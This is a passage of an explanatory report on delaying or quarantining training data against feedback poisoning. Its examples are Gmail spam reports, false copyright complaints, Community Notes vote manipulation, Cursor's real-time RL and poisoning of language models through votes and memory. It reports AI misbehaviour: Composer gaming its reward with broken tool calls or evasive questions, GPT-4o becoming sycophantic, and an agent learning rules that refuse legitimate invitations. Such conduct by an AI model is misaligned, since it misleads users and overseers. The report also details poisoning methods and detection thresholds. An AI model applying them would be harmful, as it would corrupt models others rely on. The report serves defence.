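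The user is artificial, and Jiang and colleagues note that studies of real users have had mixed results. An analysis of film ratings found that people's choices narrowed over time, while a study of Facebook found that users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

This narrowing is a real distribution shift, so an alarm from a detector that compares new data with old would be statistically correct, even though nobody has attacked the system and all the records are genuine. If the detector compares this week with last week, the alarms stop once both weeks consist of the same five items. The narrowed data are then the norm, and an attempt to show people more variety could raise the next alarm. If the detector compares this week with the month of the launch, the alarms may never stop.

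Holding the data doesn't stop the process either, because the old model keeps showing the same items during the hold, and in Jiang and colleagues' model the user's interests keep changing in response. The held clicks also depend on which items the old model showed. To find out whether tastes have really changed, a site could show randomly chosen items to a small share of visitors and keep their clicks separate. Those clicks still reflect what the visitors saw in the past, but the current model did not select the items. Comparing them with the held clicks also helps with an attack like the one on video T, as long as the attacker can't choose to place accounts in the random group.

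### The campaigns against Gmail

The best public evidence of repeated attacks on a deployed model's training data comes from Google. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter with false "not spam" reports. These were attacks on training, because the reports help the spammer only if the filter learns from them. Bursztein doesn't give the number of reports or say whether any attempt succeeded.

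He recommends countering such attempts with the cap on reports per user, the comparison of old and new classifiers and the golden dataset described earlier. He would also limit how much training data a small group of network addresses can supply. As an alternative to the cap, he suggests giving each successive report from a user less weight. If the nth report from an account counted for 1/n, a thousand reports from one account would count as about 7.5 reports. Like the cap, this does little against a spammer with thousands of accounts.

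None of these measures quarantines training data. The closest measure in Bursztein's article is his advice to have controls ready "to delay or halt processing" while engineers debug a classifier, which he gives for new kinds of attack in general, not for user reports. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who skews one of them still has to get past the others. Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine holds back mail before delivery, not training data.

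A hold could well have helped here, because the surges were large enough for Google to notice, and a false report is much less useful to an attacker if the campaign ends before the filter learns from it. Four attempts in about three months is a rate of 16 a year. At that rate, using the illustrative damage and review figures from the earlier break-even example, holding would be worthwhile if there were fewer than about 270 other alarms a year. A service under regular attack can tolerate many more false alarms than one attacked once a year.

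Honest events can produce the same surge, as the shop's new receipts did, but finding such an event doesn't rule out an attack. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a wave of new attempts to steal its cloud computing power for mining. Spammers can likewise file their reports during a sale season, when the provider expects more reports.

If the provider quarantines all "not spam" reports, it harms senders whose mail the filter wrongly marks as spam. A village sports club that has just changed its mailing software probably can't telephone the provider as a large shop can, and its members' reports may be the only evidence that its mail isn't spam.

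### Complaints that act at once

In a second kind of abuse, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization, people use complaints or ratings to make a system punish legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push the CNN app down the app stores' rankings. He classes this as data poisoning, but false ratings can lower an app's ranking by lowering its average rating, even if no model is trained on them. The same ratings can also poison a model that is trained on them.

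| False record | Immediate effect | What a model could learn from it later |
|---|---|---|
| "Not spam" reports on spam | Little or none | That the spammer's mail is good |
| One-star ratings | The app falls in the rankings | That people dislike similar apps |
| Copyright complaints | The platform suspends an account | That the account's posts broke the rules |
| Votes on a fact-checking note | The note appears or disappears | Which voters tend to agree with each other |

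The last column applies only if the platform uses the records for training, which outsiders often can't tell.

Meta has removed accounts for mass reporting, which means working together to get someone's posts or account wrongly taken down. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, describes a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. It filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. A quarantine that looks for fake accounts would therefore have missed some of the complaints. Gleicher doesn't say how many complaints succeeded or whether they entered any training data.

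More recent disclosures add little. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has chapters on fraud, influence operations, terrorism, spyware and AI, but none on mass reporting. It also describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which Meta believes someone was probably storing for later use as "pre-aged" accounts. In the earlier spam example, 5,500 accounts were enough to start a hold every week, so a stock of this size could supply a hundred different sets of accounts for that attack. Such a stock also weakens any rule that holds only reports from new accounts, because the attacker can buy old ones.

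Meta also says that it protects its AI models by filtering out training data from known influence operations and sources linked to espionage. This excludes data by source, with no waiting period, and works only for sources Meta has already identified.

False copyright complaints are better documented. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) summarizes a BBC investigation of scammers who pose as rights holders and file repeated complaints against an Instagram account. Instagram suspends the account, and the scammers ask for money to withdraw the complaints. Meta doesn't verify a complaint when it arrives. One victim said he paid $50 in cryptocurrency because Meta could take weeks to deal with his case, and the scammers immediately targeted him again. In an Indian court case, Meta acknowledged that 13 copyright notices against one user were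 fraudulent.

False copyright claims have targeted journalists and archivists, among others. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the archivists' pages almost immediately, before they could respond. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* describes how Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe, lost its Instagram page and got it back after filing complaints. Reporters traced the claim against one story, about a presidential decree, to a gamer in Pakistan.

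Holding the penalty is what would help these victims. If Instagram checked who was complaining before it suspended anyone, the scam would mostly stop working. But checking first also leaves harmful posts up for longer. When someone posts a video of a shooting, thousands of honest people may report it within an hour, and their complaints can look like a coordinated campaign. If the platform held those complaints, it would ignore the people trying to get the video removed, but acting on such surges automatically would let a network silence the next activist it targets. A platform can use the surge to choose which posts its staff review first, and let them decide whether to act. Bursztein similarly advises that feedback should not lead to a penalty until the operator has assessed whether it is authentic and combined it with other signals.

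Holding back training data becomes useful after a takedown if the platform uses past takedowns as examples of rule-breaking. A wrongful takedown then trains the model to treat similar posts as violations, the model removes more of them, and those removals become further examples. The platform could keep each takedown out of training until the time for an appeal has passed. Appeals are late labels, and if they take weeks, a hold of a few days would miss most of them. They also undercount mistakes, because a victim who pays a scammer may never appeal, and the record may then look like a genuine dispute that the two sides settled.

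Dates are less reliable here than in a spam filter. According to Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026), false claimants can set up websites and backdate them to appear to have published the material first. Wang and Feizi's guarantees assume attackers can't backdate. The platform still knows when each complaint arrived, so it can enforce a waiting period, but it can't use the claimed publication date to decide who is telling the truth.

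Honest activity can set off these defences too. In October 2026, during nationwide demonstrations and shortly before the US midterm elections, an automated security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest group. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta found that Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like a bot's. An automated review about an hour later found that the suspension was a mistake. Nobody had filed false reports, and nothing suggests that the episode changed a model. But the suspension came on one of the days when the group most needed its account. This may well not be a coincidence, since people use their accounts most heavily during the events they care about, and a detector tuned to sudden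 activity will tend to make its mistakes at those times.

### Votes on Community Notes

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X, and Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar ones. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, which makes coordinated voting unusually easy to see.

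As Selvam and colleagues explain, the core of the system learns from past ratings and predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A viewpoint is a single number that in practice mostly reflects political leaning. A note's score rises if both sides like it but stays low if only one does, because the last term can explain support from one side but not from both. A note normally needs a score above 0.40 to appear.

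Because the system infers viewpoints from ratings, an attacker can place his accounts on both sides by choosing how they rate ordinary notes. All of the accounts then rate the target note as helpful, and the system counts this as agreement between opponents. In a simulation with real ratings data, Selvam and colleagues had 100 accounts rate 100 notes each. The accounts ended up with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers most of the intended range.

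They then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each recent note above the threshold. Fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores and up to 31.6 percent of all notes below the threshold. No note that the system had scored as clearly unhelpful could pass the threshold with so few. Ten ratings would cost about $30.50, at $3 a month for each account's phone number and 5 cents of labour per rating.

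The estimate covers only the core calculation. X also looks for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. An attacker who reuses the same accounts becomes easier to spot. Honest contributors also notice a bad note once it appears and can vote it down.

Holding ratings would do little against this attack, because the preparatory ratings look like any other contributor's and ten votes are too few to stand out as a surge. Holding only the favourable votes wouldn't be enough either, since Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. If all the existing raters are on one side and like the note, a "not helpful" vote from someone further out on the same side makes the system attribute more of the disagreement to viewpoint, which raises the rating it predicts from a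 neutral person.

X instead asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and recalculates each note's score from those requested ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note doesn't appear. An attacker with many accounts can't choose which of them X will ask. If X asked 1 percent of contributors, he would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000 per note. But someone who wants to block a good note might be able to do it by adding false praise until the two scores differ too much. Bursztein describes a similar trick, in which attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's posts in the hope that the platform will punish those people.

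In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters to study attackers who try to keep helpful notes from appearing. The system ignores raters who often disagree with its final decisions, and this filter worked while dishonest raters were rare. It failed when about 12 percent of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, because they could then change the decisions and no longer disagreed with them often enough to be ignored. The only notes that appeared were unhelpful. Coordinated groups of 5 to 20 percent of raters could also suppress chosen notes. These results come from simulated raters and don't account for all of X's later safeguards, but any quarantine that judges new data by the current model's decisions risks the same failure.

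There is some evidence of real campaigns. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost it after about 24 hours. Two channels made at least twenty other such requests.

It's hard to know how much the campaign contributed, because many notes disappear anyway. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2 percent later lost that status. Displaying a note sharply increased the number of ratings it received. Raters with views like the note author's became more supportive. Those with opposing views became more negative, and their ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes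 on health and politics and notes on posts by influential users were more likely to disappear.

In this real-world data, the system's decision to show a note creates a feedback loop by changing both how many people rate the note and how they vote. A detector that compares ratings before and after display would raise an alarm for a large share of notes, and in most cases it could not tell a Telegram campaign from thousands of people who saw the note and disliked it.

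X publishes the rules for its hold on notes. In March 2025, it introduced a 30-minute wait for every note that qualifies for display. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. Contributors see a preview and keep rating during the wait, and the note appears if it still qualifies once the new ratings are counted. This quarantines only the system's output, because the ratings continue to enter the calculation. There seems to be no public sign that X, Meta or Google routinely holds suspicious feedback out of training in the same way.

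The wait may reveal that a note has only narrow support, but it does little against a campaign that begins after the note appears, like the one on Telegram. It also delays good notes. X allows the model to delay up to 60 percent of the notes that go on to keep their "helpful" status, compared with 25 percent before the change. Three hours is short compared with the average of 26 hours a note takes to appear, according to Truong and colleagues. But most people have already seen the post by the time a note appears, and every extra hour helps anyone who wants a false story to spread unchallenged.

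## Language models updated from user feedback

People rate chatbot answers too, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some developers train their models on the ratings. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) explains that a conventional language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen after release. A false rating therefore normally has no effect until the developer next trains the model, which may be months later. The developer can use that time to check the ratings, even without a formal quarantine.

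The company behind Cursor, an AI coding program, cut the gap to hours. SpaceXAI has since acquired the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

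0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours showing it only when p is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer to reject.

In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, its larger coding model. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it works like this:

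1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through test suites, including CursorBench, a set of private programming tasks.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates these improvements took.

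The tests at step 4 check the updated model, but the post does not describe any quarantine for the data that enter training at step 3. If someone submitted enough false responses, the model's behaviour could change for other users the same day, unless the tests happened to cover that behaviour.

The test suite can also leak into the training data. CursorBench draws mostly on Cursor's own code. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company keeps this code out of training. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier snapshot of the code accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model Cursor built with SpaceXAI. The company left CursorBench out of the published results and removed the code from the data for future models. Nothing suggests that the leak affected the tests run on Composer every five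 hours. Checking incoming data for test material would protect the tests at step 4 without a waiting period.

### Why old data lose value

Cursor wants fresh data because its training method works best on outputs from the model being trained. The method estimates which changes to the weights would raise the average reward, and the estimate is right only if each kind of output appears in the data as often as the current model would produce it.

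Suppose an older version chose equally often between two ways of fixing a bug, A and B, while the current version chooses A nine times in ten. B makes up half the examples in the older data, five times its current share. The developer can correct for this by counting each B example as 0.2 and each A example as 1.8. But for long outputs, the corrections multiply across tokens. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 percent higher than the old one, the whole output counts about 21,000 times, and a single example can outweigh all the others. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

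If Cursor held all data for a week, it would be training on data from a model about 34 versions old. It could avoid the mismatch by serving the same version until that version's data had cleared the hold, but then it could update only about once a week. A hold of an hour or two would fit the update cycle better, though it would leave time only for automated checks.

Held feedback can be useful in other ways. In his talk, Robinson said that Cursor also classifies the weaknesses users report and builds tests and training tasks around them. One kind of task removes a feature from a working program and rewards the model if its replacement passes the program's tests. Such a task doesn't go out of date when the model changes, so delaying the feedback by a week does little harm. A false complaint might mislead the company about what to work on, but it can't directly set a reward. *Sequential Data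 Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that when rewards come from fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, training uses no outside ratings that an attacker could poison.

### Leaving data out can reward bad behaviour

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which taught Composer to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

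Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns nothing, because Cursor throws the example away. Training discourages failed attempts but not broken calls, so broken calls become more common. The same incentive teaches Tab to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail, which is what Cursor wanted. For Composer, Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

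In a related problem, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

A quarantine can create the same incentive if the model's own behaviour affects which examples go into it. For example, a developer might hold sessions with unusually long outputs because they look suspicious. If reviewers reject most of these sessions, or the system deletes them unread after a deadline, training doesn't penalize the model for long failures. Training may then make long failures more common, filling the quarantine with them.

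In principle, a hold that eventually releases every example avoids this problem, because the model still receives the penalty. But in a loop as fast as Cursor's, the example is dozens of versions old by the time it is released and has lost much of its value for training, so a temporary hold can have much the same effect as a permanent exclusion.

It is safer to choose which sessions to quarantine using a criterion the model can't influence, such as the age of the user's account. The developer can also track the share of each version's sessions that is quarantined. If that share rises with every update while the mix of users stays the same, the model may be learning to behave in ways that get its sessions quarantined. Counting quarantined sessions as failures would remove the incentive to do this, but then anyone who could get sessions quarantined could train the model to avoid whatever it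 did in them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when the model doesn't do its job. That seems right as long as the users are honest.

### What a few hundred votes can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one dishonest user could achieve with only prompts and votes. The user can't write the model's answers or access the training system, so the model has to produce a false statement before the user can vote for it. The researchers mixed simulated votes from this attacker with ordinary feedback and used them to train two small open models, Zephyr 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The main results are for Zephyr.

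| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, two-choice questions | 200 of 2,000 | Model chose the false claim 51 or 65 percent of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 |
| Belief in false financial news, two-choice questions | 200 of 2,000 | 81 percent, up from 34 |
| The same | 100, with 10,000 clean ones | 73 percent |
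| Code that skips a security check, open-ended tasks | 200 of 2,000 | 60 percent of solutions |
| False claims, open-ended questions | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16 percent of answers |

The changes affected anyone who asked the trained model about these subjects, not only the attacker. They were much weaker when the model answered factual questions in its own words. Its answers then reverted to what it had learned before, even with datasets of up to 5,000 examples and as many as 40 percent of them poisoned. Insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it. The effect was also smaller with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes. With DPO, the model chose the false claim in 11 percent of two-choice questions and stated it in 5 percent of open-ended answers. The experiment did not use a live service, and commercial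 developers may have safeguards that it lacked.

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, not their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones mostly concern other things and so don't counteract them. If that also holds for large models, millions of honest users offer less protection than one might expect.

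A drift detector that monitors the total number of votes would almost certainly miss this attack. For a service whose votes vary as much as the email provider's reports, 200 extra votes in a day are only a fifth of a standard deviation. The attacker could also add about 46 votes a day without CUSUM detecting them, and would reach 200 in less than five days. Tests of the finished model may miss the attack too, because it hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test.

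A detector that counted votes by subject would have a better chance of catching the attack, since 200 votes about an animal nobody has heard of would stand out. But keeping a separate count for every subject would cause many false alarms. Searching for near-identical prompts would catch an attacker who barely changed the wording, though Hillel and colleagues found that varying the wording did not weaken the attack. With a limit of ten votes per account, an attacker could still cast 200 votes by opening 20 accounts.

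An unconditional hold would help with some of these claims. A false report that the stock market fell 9 percent today is hard to check in the first minutes but easy a week later. Waiting doesn't help with the insecure code, which an automated scanner can flag at once. It also doesn't help with the invented animal, because a reviewer has to search for evidence that it exists, and that search will be no easier next week.

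### Earlier preference poisoning, and later doubts

This work builds on studies of attackers with more control. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added false preferences for answers that praised or criticized a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. On one dataset, where about 5 percent of the preferences were false, the reward model scored the attacker's answer above the one people had originally chosen in 88 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent without the false preferences. In most experiments, a single round of training then doubled how often the language model produced such answers.

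In one study, detection was ineffective because the poisoned answers closely resembled good ones. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack. A developer releasing quarantined data could therefore reduce the harm from a poisoned batch by using it in only one stage of training.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 examples. Earlier work with a different training method had needed at least 4 percent. But this attacker chose the most influential examples by first training a model on the clean data, which an ordinary user can't do. Poisoning random examples was far less effective. Attacks without a trigger also needed much more poison, and poisoning a carefully chosen 25 percent of the data worked about as well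 as poisoning a random 50 percent.

Two papers from October 2026 differ on how reliably poisoned preferences change a model's behaviour. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8 percent of the preferences for a small model that handles images and text. On two tasks the effect was strong by the second pass through the data and stayed strong through the fifth, so more training on the same mixture didn't remove it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 percent of the preferences used to train two models, to make them express negative opinions about AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs but produced such answers much less reliably on new prompts. Like the open-ended results in *LLM Hypnosis*, this suggests that a poisoned preference doesn't always lead to poisoned behaviour.

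### Honest ratings that made ChatGPT flatter people

The best-documented failure linked to user ratings did not involve an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased sycophancy further. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

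The update scored well on fixed test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a canary test, and like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which is harder to influence with flattery because people tend to replace code that doesn't work.

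The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty version for several days, even though the old one was available.

Quarantining the ratings to look for poisoned data would have found nothing, since most people presumably meant what they clicked. A hold would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to learn something else, such as whether people who liked an answer still thought it was good advice a month later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Labels for long-term satisfaction arrive late, so using them causes a delay, as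 a quarantine would.

OpenAI also said that it would let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say what happened to the ratings that people gave the sycophantic model's answers before the rollback. A developer in this position has reason to set those ratings aside after the rollback, because the model they rate was sycophantic.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence about continual training, though people often cite it as an early case of poisoning by users. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but never published how Tay learned. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning, so quarantining training data would not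 have stopped them.

### Agents that remember

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools and carry out tasks, and some keep learning from use. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent in the background on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's correction or a tool's output. A website or program that can influence a tool's output may therefore be able to influence the training without submitting any user feedback.

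More often, an agent saves notes and reads them in later sessions while its weights stay the same. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single malicious note can affect an agent's behaviour for a long time, and that agents which save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit. Existing defences against malicious instructions in web pages and documents did not cover these attacks. A hold triggered by a distribution shift would not help here, because one note does not cause a shift. The agent has to check or hold each note before relying on it.

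*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts the defences by when they act: before the agent saves a note, when it retrieves one, or just before a note affects a decision. A quarantine acts before the note is saved. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes the nearest example, which keeps untrusted candidate notes apart from trusted memory until the surrounding software approves them. Approved notes must follow a fixed structure and carry little authority, which restricts what the agent can remember.

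Notes are easier to remove than training examples because an operator can delete one note without touching the rest. But the agent may already have summarized that note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for cases where an agent summarizes a malicious web page and the summary then looks like the agent's own work. It proposes passing the label "untrusted" on to everything derived from the page and barring such notes from triggering actions. With these labels, an agent could immediately accept what its user says directly, such as a new address, and quarantine only what comes from elsewhere.

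Some agents turn past experience into reusable skills or rules. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the practice tasks from which an agent develops skills. Users can supply these tasks. In one version, the agent still gives the correct answer but adds a malicious link when a trigger is present, so a test of correctness would not reveal the problem.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks a defence that writes new security rules after each attack it detects. An attacker tries to add an outsider to a private channel. The defence blocks the attempt, but it also learns a rule so broad that the agent refuses legitimate invitations. The attacker gains from this reaction even though the original attack fails, like the spammer who provokes a hold every week. Not every attack of this kind worked. The excess refusals became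 less frequent after a long period of ordinary use, but the rule stayed in memory. The operator could quarantine each new rule, first testing it on past legitimate requests and counting how many it would refuse.

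## Measured costs of models that adapt late

Applying the break-even rule requires an estimate of the daily loss from a stale model, and several companies and research groups have measured something close to it. Most delayed the whole update, so users got an old version of the model, or delayed only the labels, so the model received new inputs before the correct answers. Hardly any delayed only the suspect data, as a quarantine usually does.

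An unconditional hold delays every example by h days, so today's model has learned exactly what a model without the hold had learned h days ago. Testing an h-day-old model on today's data therefore shows how much the hold would reduce accuracy, apart from any feedback loop. Holding only a small part of the data should reduce accuracy less on average, although it can also skew what the model learns.

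### Advertising and recommendation

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports an early experiment in delaying the whole update. Facebook's engineers trained models on one day of clicks and tested them on each of the next six days. They measured normalized entropy, the model's average log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate. Lower values are better. The models got worse with age, and training daily instead of weekly lowered normalized entropy by about 1 percent.

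In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) at ByteDance trained a model on five days of public advertising data from the company Criteo. For the next two days, they either left the model unchanged or updated it at regular intervals. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The unchanged model averaged about 79.43 percent, compared with 79.66 percent for updates every five hours, 79.78 for every hour and 79.80 for every half-hour. The unchanged model was about a day old on average, so holding back all data for one day would lose roughly 0.37 points here compared with half-hourly updates.

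In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, continual training raised AUC by 14 to 18 percent over batch training on each of seven days, about thirty times the gain on the Criteo data. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the gain was so much larger or say how old the batch-trained model was, so we can't calculate from this result how much a hold of a particular length would lower AUC.

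Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also delayed whole updates in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, using data that included records from ByteDance. AUC was 0.19 to 2.24 percent lower without updates than with roughly hourly ones. They cite industry studies in which a 0.1 percent fall in accuracy could cost millions in revenue, and update delays of more than five minutes measurably reduced engagement. By these figures, even quarantining all data for one hour is expensive for a large platform.

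*Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that Yandex Music has tested on live users but not yet deployed to everyone. Half of all listening events reach an updated model within 45 minutes. Holding new data for a week would make that delay about 225 times as long, but automated checks could run during the 15 minutes the system already spends gathering each session's events. The streaming service in *TubiFM* (2026) retrains its model daily. Both companies' live tests compared a new model with the existing system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fresh data.

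*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) compares two kinds of delay in a search advertising system that summarizes each user's past behaviour as a list of numbers. Using an old version of the model that writes the summaries reduced performance much more than using a summary that lagged behind the user's latest behaviour. A six-month-old version of the model lost 3.40 points of "gain", the paper's measure of performance.

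Six months is much longer than any likely quarantine. But the design suggests a useful compromise, where an operator keeps new clicks out of training but still uses them as input. Someone who starts looking at tents today can then see more tents, even though the model hasn't been trained on those clicks.

### When only the labels are late

In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), Csaba, Zhang and colleagues delayed only the labels. Their model classified each batch of photographs as it arrived but received the correct labels 10, 50 or 100 batches later. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost compared with a model that received labels immediately.

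| Label delay | Where a photo was taken | Which landmark it shows | Yearbook portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 50 batches | 7.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| 100 batches | 8.6 | 9.3 | 34 |

In the first two columns, the shortest delay caused at least half of the loss. For photo locations, ten batches are only 1,280 of the 39 million pictures. Csaba and colleagues cite earlier work that offers a likely explanation. Pictures of the same category arrive in bursts, so a model that gets labels promptly can do well by repeating recent answers, without learning much about the pictures. Even a short delay removes that advantage. Spam campaigns also come in bursts, so a spam report may well be most useful to a filter in the first few hours after it is made.

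The yearbook portraits contain a sudden shift in the 1970s, when men's appearance changed. Accuracy dipped slightly and soon recovered when labels arrived promptly, but it fell further and recovered later when they were delayed by 10 or 50 batches. The 34-point loss is an extreme case, because the delay of 100 batches is a third of that stream.

Faster labels don't always help. When Sadeghian and colleagues shortened the label delay in their policy experiments from 800 examples to 200, the graduated policy's score rose by 2,447 points on one group of streams. Removing the delay raised it by only 1,796. On another set of streams, made from insect recordings, removing the delay lowered the score by 21,179 points. Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that the effect of delay depends on the stream. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) focuses on the ratio of the label delay to the speed of drift,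 which is a sensible starting point because a week's delay matters much less if the right answers change over a year than over a fortnight.

### Malware and intrusion detection

Security models can become outdated quickly because attackers change their methods and ordinary software changes too. For example, the Android classifier that Pendlebury and colleagues tested did much worse without monthly retraining.

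*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors that learn what normal activity looks like and flag everything else, so any change in normal activity causes errors. On logs from a supercomputer, a detector that was never updated had F-scores of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.42 in three successive periods. In the paper's own method, people label the new logs that best represent the change. The third-period F-score was about 0.65 after a single update in the first period, but below 0.45 when the update came in the second.

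In that experiment, a late update did not fully repair the damage. Han and colleagues suggest that recovery was harder because the shift had grown by then. A model may therefore not catch up as soon as a quarantine ends, though the experiment used only one dataset, and a very irregular one. Adding fresh data to the old was not enough either. Retraining on old and new logs together, with the same number of labels, gave scores of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.43, hardly better than never updating.

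Han and colleagues also tried their method on logs from a power company's control system. The table shows false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

These false alarms take up time that people might otherwise spend reviewing held data, so a long quarantine could slow that review.

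Few security experiments seem to vary only the label delay. The closest figure comes from Miller and colleagues, whose detector caught up to 8 percentage points more malware when it got corrected labels after a week.

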